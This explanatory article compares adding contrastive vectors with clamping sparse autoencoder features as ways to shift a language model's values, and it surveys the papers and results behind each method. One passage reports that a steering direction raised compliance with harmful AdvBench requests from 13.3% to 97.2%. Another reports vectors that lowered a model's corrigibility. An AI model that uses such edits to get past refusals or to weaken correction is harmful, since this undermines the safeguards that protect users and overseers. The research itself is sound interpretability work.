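# Clamping sparse autoencoder features versus adding contrastive vectors to shift a language model's values

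## What it means to shift a model's values through its activations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers to questions about morality, politics, or what matters in life tend to lean one way. Developers usually change that lean by training the model further or giving it written instructions. Steering instead changes the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, and leaves its weights (the parameters set by training) unchanged.

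Researchers steer a model towards a value in two main ways. One adds a vector that they compute from examples that express the value and examples that do not. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to split the activations into components that people can label, then holds one of those components at a chosen level.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector encodes only the token and its position in the text. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, brings in information from earlier tokens, does further computation, and adds the result to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.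 It picks one, appends it to the text, and starts again.

The running vector is the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an early model that much steering research used, it has 1,600 numbers per token. Steering is possible because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's contribution, so information can persist across many layers. If a researcher adds a vector halfway through the model, every later layer receives it as part of its input, just as it receives the output of earlier layers.

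### Concepts as directions

A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and adding a multiple of a fixed vector moves that point along the vector's direction. Steering assumes that some directions correspond to concepts. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In its best-known example, from 2013, the difference between a model's vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between its vectors for "man" and "woman".

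In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. There is plenty of support for the weak version, including a liberal–conservative direction in the middle layers of three models with about seven billion parameters each. But Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for one concept in one model is poor evidence that the same holds for another concept or another model.

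Researchers tried to recover the state of the board from the activations of a small network trained on records of Othello games. They used a linear probe, a classifier that can only use directions in the activations. The probe was right 62 to 75% of the time when it had to tell black stones from white, but 99% of the time when it had to tell "my" stones from "your" stones. The network did represent the board along directions, but they tracked whose stones they were rather than their color, which the researchers had looked for first. I see no reason to expect "loyalty" or "fairness" to match a model's directions any better than "black" and "white" did.

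There is at least some direct evidence that moral values correspond to directions in a model's activations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and checked whether text about each concern lay further along its direction than text about mere social convention. This held for all five concerns in seven models without chat training, at least at the best layer. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations and were typically smallest for loyalty. At the low end, the two groups of text overlap almost completely, so these directions reflect differences in group averages and may not separate individual texts.

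Models seem to represent many more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that they represent concepts as directions that are nearly but not exactly at right angles. If so, pushing the stream along one concept's direction will also move it slightly along others. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these directions.

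### The two methods and where they came from

To build a contrastive vector, a researcher collects texts that express a value and texts that do not, keeping the two sets as similar as possible otherwise. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first. The researcher then adds a multiple of this difference to the stream at the same layer as the model runs. A positive multiple should make the model express the value more, and a negative one less. The method needs new examples for each value, and the vector will include any other differences between the sets.

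A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, with an activation level for each token and a decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the stream when it is active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. Labels come later, when a person or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. Clamping then fixes the chosen feature's activation at a set level, whatever the input. (Some work on "feature steering" instead adds a constant multiple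 of the decoder direction, which is a different operation.)

Both methods are recent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as "Hate" from "Love". With that vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Later that year, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and targeted behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless) and corrigibility (accepting correction and modification). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders back to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. In May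 2024 Templeton and colleagues used them to change Claude 3 Sonnet's stated preferences and biases. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version, open to the public for 24 hours, in which one feature was turned up without retraining or hidden instructions. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll.

### A value is more than a topic

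Golden Gate Claude was a striking demonstration, but what it demonstrated was control over a topic. Shifting a value asks for something else.

In steering research, a model's "value" in practice means a stable tendency in its answers to questionnaires, moral scenarios or choices, and a shift is a change in that tendency. Researchers can measure this without settling whether a model holds values in the sense that a person does. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 50 multiple-choice questions about corrigibility that they had not used to build the steering vector. The model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted.

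Stability matters because unsteered models can answer inconsistently. Yu and colleagues cite work in which models endorse a principle in the abstract but contradict it when judging concrete cases, and other work in which a model's moral justifications change with the apparent identity of the user. A tendency that appears on only one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of a value.

Steering can make a model discuss a value without making it favour that value. Suppose someone asks two steered models whether to leave a cousin's garage for a cheaper one across town. The first answers, "Loyalty is among the oldest themes in ethics, and loyalty to family has a special place in it. Still, you owe nobody your custom. Take the cheaper garage." The second answers, "Stay with him. He has looked after your car for years, and a small saving is a poor reason to walk away." Only the second answer favours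 loyalty, but it never uses the word, so a test based on mentions of loyalty would count the wrong model as the success.

Early experiments changed both the topics a model brought up and the attitudes it expressed. Turner and colleagues built one vector by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and another from a sentence about constantly discussing weddings and its negation. Adding the wedding vector made the model bring up weddings. The love vector changed the attitude that the text expressed, which is closer to a value, though still some way from one.

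Feature labels are especially easy to misread as predictions of how steering will change a model's values, because they come from the passages that activate the features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a feature for "gender bias awareness" that is active on discussions of gender bias. The model's gender bias score rose by 10% as steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, although the label might suggest that it would fall. Anthropic suggests that automatic labels capture a feature's topic but not necessarily its direction. Some features do seem to shift answers in the direction their labels suggest. Over the same range, steering a feature labelled as a pro-life and anti-abortion stance raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But nobody could have known from the labels alone which of the two features would behave as expected.

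Contrastive vectors can also encode the topic of the examples along with the value. If every positive example mentions loyalty and no negative example does, the difference between their activations will partly represent loyalty as a topic. The researcher can at least guard against this by writing pairs in which both texts discuss loyalty and only one approves of it.

### Frameworks and tests for values

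Most of the vocabulary for describing values comes from two psychological theories. One of them, Shalom Schwartz's, arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The ten fall into four broader groups: self-transcendence, self-enhancement, conservation and openness to change. The circle is attractive for steering because it predicts side effects, since raising one value ought to lower those opposite it.

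Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, called foundations. The standard list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Care and fairness form an "individualizing" cluster, and the other three form a "binding" one. Some psychologists instead reduce moral judgment to perceived harm, and the foundations are correlated even in studies that recover several of them.

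The table lists the tests that matter most for work on steering.

| Test | What it measures | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ-21 (Portrait Values Questionnaire) | Schwartz's ten values, with 21 items | Ratings of how much the respondent resembles a described person, averaged for each value after subtracting the respondent's overall mean |
| MFQ-2 (Moral Foundations Questionnaire, second version) | The moral foundations, with fairness split into equality and proportionality | Ratings of statements on a five-point scale, averaged for each foundation |
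| ValueBench | Several hundred value dimensions from existing psychological inventories | A second model rates how far each written answer leans towards the value |
| BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) | Nine kinds of social bias, including age, disability and gender | Multiple-choice questions about people; the score rises as answers follow stereotypes more often than they go against them |
| Model-written opinion questions | Stances on subjects such as abortion and immigration | The share of multiple-choice answers that take a given side |

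A questionnaire designed for people needs adapting to detect a small shift in a model. Yu and colleagues compute the expected rating from the probability the model assigns to each possible rating, which reveals a shift even when the most likely rating stays the same. Anthropic instead sampled ten answers to each question and warned that this made the results noisy. It also conceded that fixed multiple-choice questions capture only a narrow part of what a model does. This limitation applies to every test in the table except ValueBench, and it is serious if the aim is to change the advice a model gives in ordinary conversation.

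Using tests from more than one framework helps a little. Yu and colleagues built their vectors from short scenarios about moral foundations and used the MFQ-2 as the main measure, but they also used Schwartz's PVQ-21 questionnaire and a single question about political views. If a vector had only picked up the style of the scenarios, there is no obvious reason why it would shift answers on the PVQ-21 in the pattern that psychologists find in people.

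### Which method to use for a value

Someone who wants to raise or lower a particular value can therefore choose between adding a contrastive vector and clamping a sparse autoencoder feature. A contrastive vector takes little compute, and the person who builds it decides what it contrasts, but each value needs its own examples. A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, but then provides millions of features to search. The hope is that clamping a single labelled feature will make a narrower edit that an outsider can inspect.

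Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods early on, in a few case studies. They built each vector from the few examples they had used to find a feature, subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. Most of these vectors failed to steer the model as expected, even where the feature had worked. They limited this conclusion to vectors built from very few examples, which was right because Panickssery and colleagues had needed hundreds of pairs to get a clean vector. Five months later, Anthropic still listed a comparison with activation steering as something its evaluation had not covered.

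## Building a contrastive vector for a value

Computing a contrastive vector takes only a few lines of code. Most of the work goes into preparing the examples, which are also the source of many failures.

### The procedure

A contrastive vector for security, one of Schwartz's ten values, can be built from passages that express security and passages that don't. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried generating both sets with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. Words like "digital", "online" and "financial" were common in the positive passages but rare in the negative ones. Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were nearly absent from the other. A vector built from these passages would partly represent digital and financial topics rather than security.

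Jin and colleagues then changed the instructions so that GPT-4o first wrote a varied set of positive passages, then rewrote each one so that the character acted on the opposite value, keeping the setting, pronouns and sentence structure as close as possible. This reduced the number of one-sided words from 22 to 8. The remaining words were more closely related to security itself, such as "safe" and "secure" on one side and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other. A hundred such pairs were enough for one value.

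A researcher can also have the target model write the examples. To build a vector for a preference such as liking owls, *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) pairs each of 20 questions with each of ten system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). Five prompts call for the preference and five for a contrasting one, such as liking eagles. Sampling five responses to each pairing gives 500 per side before filtering.

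The next step is to run the examples through the model and record its activations. Every token has its own activation at every layer, so the researcher must choose which to keep. Some researchers keep only the last token's, while others average over the whole response, which some evidence supports. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) built vectors from a model's ordinary responses and measured their effect on the six-point Portrait Values Questionnaire. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors averaged over whole responses raised the target value's rating by 1.42 points. Vectors from only the first, middle or final five tokens lowered it by 0.12, 1.41 and 1.34 points respectively. In Qwen2.5 7B, vectors from these short windows raised the rating, but by less than those from the whole response.

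Researchers usually choose a layer by testing all of them on held-out examples and keeping the one that steers best, which tends to be near the middle of the model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found the best layer so consistent across targets that they used layer 13 for every target in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and layer 21 for every target in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5.

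The contrastive vector is then the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

With N positive activations p₁ to p_N and N negative activations q₁ to q_N, this is the same as averaging the differences pair by pair:

(p₁ + … + p_N)/N − (q₁ + … + q_N)/N = [(p₁ − q₁) + … + (p_N − q_N)]/N

Shuffling the negatives among the pairs would therefore leave v unchanged. Writing examples in pairs helps because it makes the two sets alike overall. It also lets the researcher inspect each pair's difference before averaging, as Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer*.

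Many researchers, including Yu and colleagues, next divide v by its length so that every vector has length 1. Han and colleagues leave v as it is. A multiplier of 4 can therefore produce vectors of very different lengths in two papers.

During generation, the activation h at the chosen layer becomes

h + αv

where α is the multiplier. Too large an α of either sign produces gibberish. Han and colleagues make this edit at every token, Tan and colleagues only at the last one.

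Another way to get a direction from the same examples, used by Jin and colleagues, is to train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and take the direction in which its score rises fastest. This seems to steer less well than subtracting averages. Han and colleagues trained classifiers that sorted the activations almost perfectly, but steering Llama 3.1 8B with the classifiers' directions raised the target value's rating by 0.88 points, compared with 1.45 for the difference of means. The gap in Qwen2.5 7B was similar.

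### What else ends up in the vector

Imagine a model whose residual stream has only three numbers per token. The first measures how strongly the text expresses the value, the second how far it is about a certain topic, and the third how formal it is. The positive examples average (3, 1, 2) and the negative examples average (1, 1, 0), so

v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2)

The subtraction removes topic, which both sets contain in equal amounts, but it leaves formality in v because the positive examples are more formal than the negative ones. The squared length of v is 2² + 0² + 2² = 8, and formality contributes half of it.

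The length of v is √8, or about 2.83, so an edit of length 4 in this direction is (4/2.83) × (2, 0, 2), or about (2.83, 0, 2.83). This edit moves the model as far towards formality as towards the value. If the two sets had matched on formality, v would have been (2, 0, 0), and an edit of length 4 would have moved the model the full 4 towards the value.

Adding more examples of the same kind would not help, because averaging removes differences that vary randomly from pair to pair but keeps any difference the pairs share. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely depending on which examples were drawn. Vectors built from 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A few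 hundred examples will therefore give a stable vector, but that vector may still mix the value with formality.

A real residual stream has thousands of unlabeled dimensions, so the researcher has to look for mismatches in the texts. Wang and colleagues list the usual ones: length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing. Their method, which steers a model towards particular words, discards pairs whose two halves differ in length by more than two tokens or that fail several other checks. About 130 of every 500 candidate pairs remain.

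### What to contrast the value with

Whatever the negative examples share with the positive ones cancels, so the choice of contrast largely decides what the vector means.

Jin and colleagues contrast each value with its opposite in the same situation, which cancels topic and setting and leaves the full difference between the value and its opposite. The opposite is seldom neutral, though. In the matched security examples, "freely" was common only on the negative side, so adding the security vector may also push the model away from freedom. Schwartz's circle predicts some tension between security and freedom, but here the examples already contain it.

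Another option is to contrast a value with other values. Yu and colleagues did this for the moral foundations, subtracting the average for the remaining foundations from the average for, say, care. This cancels the general moral tone and leaves what is distinctive about care. But because the other foundations are subtracted, steering towards care also steers away from fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The method therefore suits telling the foundations apart, but not raising care while leaving the others unchanged.

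If the negative examples are neutral text, subtracting them cancels very little. If the positive examples are stories about loyal friends and the negative ones are train timetables, the vector will contain loyalty, but also friendship, storytelling, emotional language and people in general.

Yu and colleagues also used violations of mere convention, such as coming to the office in pyjamas, in the same format as the moral scenarios. Both sets describe somebody breaking a rule, so rule-breaking and format cancel out. The resulting vector still contains morality in general as well as the particular foundation, and the general part will make the vectors for different foundations overlap. Because the moral scenarios describe violations, a loyalty vector built this way marks that loyalty is at stake. Only a test on the steered model can show whether adding it makes the model favour loyalty.

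Examples that express opposite values in the same situation seem like the best default for changing the advice a model gives. They hold the topic fixed, and the researcher can at least read the negative examples to see what else the vector will steer the model away from.

### Prompted and unprompted values

A model can express a value with or without being instructed to, and Han and colleagues built separate vectors for the two cases. They took 26,334 opening questions relevant to Schwartz's values from real chatbot conversations. The model answered them both without a system prompt and with one telling it to prioritise a given value. A second model then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference between the means of the two groups gave what Han and colleagues call the intrinsic vector when calculated from the unprompted answers, and the prompted vector when calculated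 from the prompted ones.

Both kinds of vector raised the target value's rating in Qwen2.5 7B. Across questionnaires in five languages, the average increase was 1.74 points for the intrinsic vectors and 2.21 for the prompted ones. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector its component along the other. What was left of the prompted vectors still raised ratings by 1.62 points, compared with only 0.47 for what was left of the intrinsic vectors, so the prompted vectors evidently contained something extra that affected the ratings.

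To identify the extra part of the prompted vector, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from it for each of the ten values. The ten differences pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48, so much of the extra part was not specific to any one value. They then added the average difference to Llama 3.1 8B while a system prompt urged the model to comply with harmful requests. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, the success rate rose from 13.3% with the system prompt alone to 97.2%. Adding the same direction also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation more closely. The researchers conclude that this direction promotes compliance with instructions.

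Compliance is a confound here, as formality was in the three-axis example. When a system prompt is used to elicit security, the answers that express security also obey the prompt, so the difference of means picks up both. The recipe in *Behavioral Couplings* should have less of this problem, because both sets of answers are generated with system prompts and mostly obey them.

The extra component may also inflate the prompted vectors' scores on questionnaires, because questionnaires are instructions to answer in a fixed format. When the model answered the same items in free text and GPT-4o scored the answers on a ten-point scale, the two kinds of vector performed almost equally, at 0.98 and 1.04 points. The intrinsic vectors also produced more varied wording. The component that both kinds share seems closest to the values themselves, since its directions for the ten values fall roughly into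 the four groups of Schwartz's circle.

### Steering advice towards a person's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used value vectors to fit a model's advice to individual people. They used a later, 19-value version of Schwartz's theory. Language models wrote 1,501 scenarios in which somebody asks for advice and two values conflict. In one, the organiser of a town festival has to decide whether to hold a night-time water-sports show beside a recovering seagrass bed. Each scenario came with two short pieces of advice, one favouring each value.

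These supplied about 137 contrast pairs per value. In each pair, the positive example was the advice that expressed the value, and the negative example was the advice for the other side. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the pair differences vary most, instead of subtracting averages. Their results are therefore more relevant to contrastive vectors in general than to the difference of means.

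The study used 152 respondents to a US survey, chosen from 959 for the diversity of their values. For each person and scenario, the system picked the two relevant values that mattered most to that person and added the vectors for both to Llama 3.1 8B. A second model then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The main score is the rank correlation between the person's priorities and those expressed in the answer, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another model graded the logic of each answer from 1 to 5.

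| Condition | Match with the person's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Prompt naming the selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuned adapter and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Steering clearly worked, but the prompt alone worked slightly better and did less damage to the logic of the answers. The prompt also named values to play down, which helped it. Adding steering to the prompt helped further, but adding a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on the same contrasts, helped more and did less damage. The model that graded logic may exaggerate the damage, since it gave the answers from the adapter and prompt 3.41, while human raters gave them 3.88. The human raters did not rate any steered answers.

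The gains also depended on the person's values. Answers matched people worst when their top values were self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, whether the model was steered, prompted or fine-tuned. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training has made the model cautious and prosocial, so it has to shift further to match these people.

### Why the same vector helps on one question and backfires on another

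Tan and colleagues were the first to measure at scale how much a contrastive vector's effect varies between inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's persona and attitudes, and tracked how the model's preference for the target answer changed on each question as the multiplier rose. In several sets, steering lowered that preference on nearly half the questions. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets. Adding the vector lowered the preference for the target answer on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the set. The average effect was still positive, so an average alone can hide failures on a large minority of questions.

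Part of the variation between questions came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, models were easier to steer towards the target when it had a particular label, and that label differed between datasets. This effect explained much of the variation in some datasets and hardly any in others.

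How well a vector steers depends more on the target behaviour than on the model or the prompt. Sets of contrastive pairs that were easy to steer in Llama 2 tended to be easy in Qwen 1.5 too. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions with seven styles of prompt, and the resulting directions steered about equally well even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Steering was stronger and backfired less often when the individual differences p − q pointed in similar directions and the two sets of activations lay well apart along v. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) argues that some behaviours have no single direction, so any straight-line edit will approximate them badly.

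How a vector is tested also affects how well it appears to work. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B along directions they had fitted by regression to scores for five personality traits. Steering reliably changed which statements the model picked from a fixed list to describe itself, but it had only a weak effect on open-ended writing, where other context in the prompt could easily override it. Tan and colleagues found that vectors usually carried over to new prompts, though with less effect, and carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. Vectors may therefore carry over less well when they are meant to move a model towards values it does not normally express.

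A researcher can partly predict how well v will steer before using it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared length of v by the total scatter of activations within the two sets. Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the vector steered. They also tested the ratio on artificial activations with a known true direction, where it closely tracked how near v came to that direction.

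But the artificial data contained only random noise, with no unwanted difference shared by all the pairs. Such a difference raises the ratio. In the three-axis example, formality doubles the squared length of v from 4 to 8, so with the same scatter the ratio would be twice as high for the mismatched examples as for the matched ones.

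## Clamping a sparse autoencoder feature

A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without any contrasting examples. The researcher then edits the residual stream along one of them.

### What the autoencoder computes

Let x be the residual stream for one token at one layer (h in the previous section). The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies x by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies an activation function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

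z = σ(Wx + b)

The list z is the sparse code. It has one entry for each feature, and z_f is the activation level of feature f. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the stream by multiplying each decoder direction by its feature's level and adding everything up, along with a fixed vector b′:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b′

The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum small:

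loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared distance between the stream and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows with the amount of activity in the code, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would have to be meaningful on its own. Templeton and colleagues penalised the sum of the levels, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. If they had left out the lengths, training could have lowered the penalty by shrinking the levels and lengthening the directions to match, without changing the reconstruction.

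Their activation function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two others, JumpReLU and TopK, are now common. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5, a raw value of 1.2 becomes 0 and a raw value of 2 stays at 2. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, combine JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features, regardless of how strongly each one activates. TopK keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly.

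### From clamping to vector addition

The reconstruction is never perfect. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If a researcher replaced x with x̂, the later layers would lose the unexplained part, and the model would behave differently even with no feature edited. Researchers therefore usually compute the error, x − x̂, before the edit and add it back afterwards. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, does this so that the edit changes only what the autoencoder explains.

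To clamp feature f to a level c, the researcher replaces z_f with c and leaves the rest of the code alone. Only one term in the decoder's sum changes, from z_f d_f to c d_f, so the new reconstruction is

x̂ + (c − z_f)d_f

Adding back the error gives

x̂ + (c − z_f)d_f + (x − x̂) = x + (c − z_f)d_f

The other features, the fixed vector and the error are the same before and after clamping, so they cancel in the difference. Clamping is therefore a form of vector addition, like steering with a contrastive vector. The direction comes from the dictionary, and the amount added, c − z_f, depends on how active the feature already is on each token.

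This also means clamping takes little compute. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a program needs only the encoder weights for feature f and its decoder direction. With TopK, it must compute every feature's activation, because whether f is among the k largest depends on all the others.

Decoder directions overlap, so an edit along one also moves the stream along others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) estimates this spillover as the size of the edit times the cosine similarity between the two directions. For example, moving the stream ten units along d_f would also move it about three units along a direction whose cosine similarity to d_f is 0.3. The estimate applies to both clamping and adding a constant, since both move the stream along d_f.

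### The dose on each token

Suppose a feature has a level of 2 on one token and 0 on the next, and its decoder direction has length 1. Clamping the feature to 10 adds 8 units to the first token and 10 to the second, so both end up at 10. Adding 10 units to each token instead leaves them at 12 and 10. Clamping the feature to 0 removes 2 units from the first token and nothing from the second. The table compares these edits with a few others.

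| Edit | Added to the stream | Token at level 2 | Token at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | (10 − z_f)d_f | +8 | +10 |
| Add 10 | 10d_f | +10 | +10 |
| Multiply by 5 | 4z_f d_f | +8 | 0 |
| Clamp to 0 (zeroing) | −z_f d_f | −2 | 0 |
| Add −2 | −2d_f | −2 | −2 |
| Clamp to −10 only where active | (−10 − z_f)d_f if z_f > 0 | −12 | 0 |

Multiplying a feature's activation can strengthen the feature only where it is already active. This could make a model emphasize loyalty more in an answer that already mentions it, but could not introduce loyalty into an answer where the feature is inactive. Clamping the activation to a high value or adding a constant to it can do so. On tokens where the feature is inactive, these two edits are identical if the constant equals the clamped value. Most features are inactive on nearly every token, so clamping and adding should often give similar results.

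One of the edits in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) clamps the feature to its average level, which lowers the feature where it is strong but slightly raises it where it is absent.

### Suppressing a value only where it is active

The difference between clamping and adding matters most when the aim is to weaken a value. Suppose a feature for deference to authority is active when the model advises an employee to obey a manager and inactive when it gives a recipe for soup. Clamping the feature to 0 can change the advice but not the recipe, because the feature is already at 0 on all of the recipe's tokens. Subtracting a contrastive vector would shift the model's activations in both responses.

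Clamping a feature to zero may be too weak to change the answer. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, 2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma chat models. They tested a feature that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation, using a question that the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature to 0 made no noticeable difference. The probability of the right answer began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer with equal confidence.

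Farrell and colleagues therefore clamped features to a negative level on tokens where they were active and left other tokens unchanged. Clamping had fewer side effects than multiplying the levels by a negative number, especially with several features at once. But with 10 to 20 features, clamping did more damage to the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions than an existing method that retrains the model.

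A negative level is also hard to interpret. ReLU never produces one, so training doesn't ensure that the opposite of a feature's decoder direction represents the opposite of its label. Sometimes the result makes sense. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for AI assistants to minus two times its highest observed level and asked Claude who it was, it answered, "I am a person who is here to help you." *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes autoencoders whose features can be positive or negative, which might suit values that come in opposing pairs.

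Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the edit mattered, or only its timing. They used the biology features to decide when to edit, but pushed along the decoder directions of randomly chosen features. In the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less of the knowledge than the biology features' own directions did, and it harmed general text prediction more. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, so the edit may only have disrupted the model whenever biology came up. Clamping a feature related to a value could likewise seem to weaken the value when it only disrupts the model.

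Selective suppression also depends on where the feature is active. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes much of the damage from unlearning with sparse autoencoders to clamping a feature wherever it is active, regardless of context. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) raises the threshold slightly so that very weak activations don't trigger the clamp. For a deference feature, the threshold would have to exclude passing mentions of managers but still include mildly deferential advice.

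### Feature steering that is really addition

Several studies of feature steering add a constant multiple of a feature's decoder direction instead of clamping the feature. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, which looked for features that make models repeat themselves. *Look Before You Steer* uses the same operation, as does *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which applies it to every token, including those of the prompt.

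These edits use the autoencoder only as a source of directions. They change every token by the same amount, whether or not the feature is active there, as adding a contrastive vector does. A negative result for "feature steering" may therefore be weak evidence about clamping, particularly if the aim was to suppress something. Readers have to check the formula to know which operation a study tested.

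### Clamping against adding in practice

Two direct tests of clamping against adding reached opposite conclusions. The larger is in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering models towards topics and other concepts. It covered 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. Adding scored 0.165 on average and clamping 0.088.

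The gap was widest in the smaller model, at 0.177 against 0.063 in layer 10. In layer 31 of the larger model, the scores were closer, at 0.140 against 0.120. A variant that raised the feature to the target level but never lowered it scored 0.090, about the same as ordinary clamping.

These results may understate how well clamping works compared with adding. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues steered the chat version with features from an autoencoder for the base model, the version before chat training. Adding needs only the decoder direction, but clamping also needs the encoder to measure z_f correctly, so a mismatch between models could hurt clamping more.

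The clamping formula in Wu and colleagues' paper also uses the value of z_f before the activation function. For an inactive feature, this value can be well below zero. If it were −15, clamping to 10 would add 25 units instead of 10. Their code may not follow the printed formula, but if it does, even a low clamp would be a large edit. That would help explain why very low clamping levels affected answers in much the same way as very high ones, which they found odd.

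Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, found that clamping worked better. He set out to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower as the landmark, using the open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. He found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of 32, with a highest observed activation of 4.77.

Louapre began by adding multiples of the feature's direction. The model behaved almost normally below about 5 units and produced strings of repeated letters well above 10. The best strength was 8.5 units, about half the usual activation norm at that layer, though the right strength depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at 8 units and wrote gibberish at 11. A request for business ideas produced no obvious effect at 8 units, but the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

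On 400 instructions, adding 8.5 units scored 1.03 out of 2 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 when the unsteered model was instructed in a system prompt to mention the tower in every answer. Clamping the feature to 8.5 instead made the tower appear more often without lowering the other two scores. Sampling less randomly and penalising repeated words then improved fluency.

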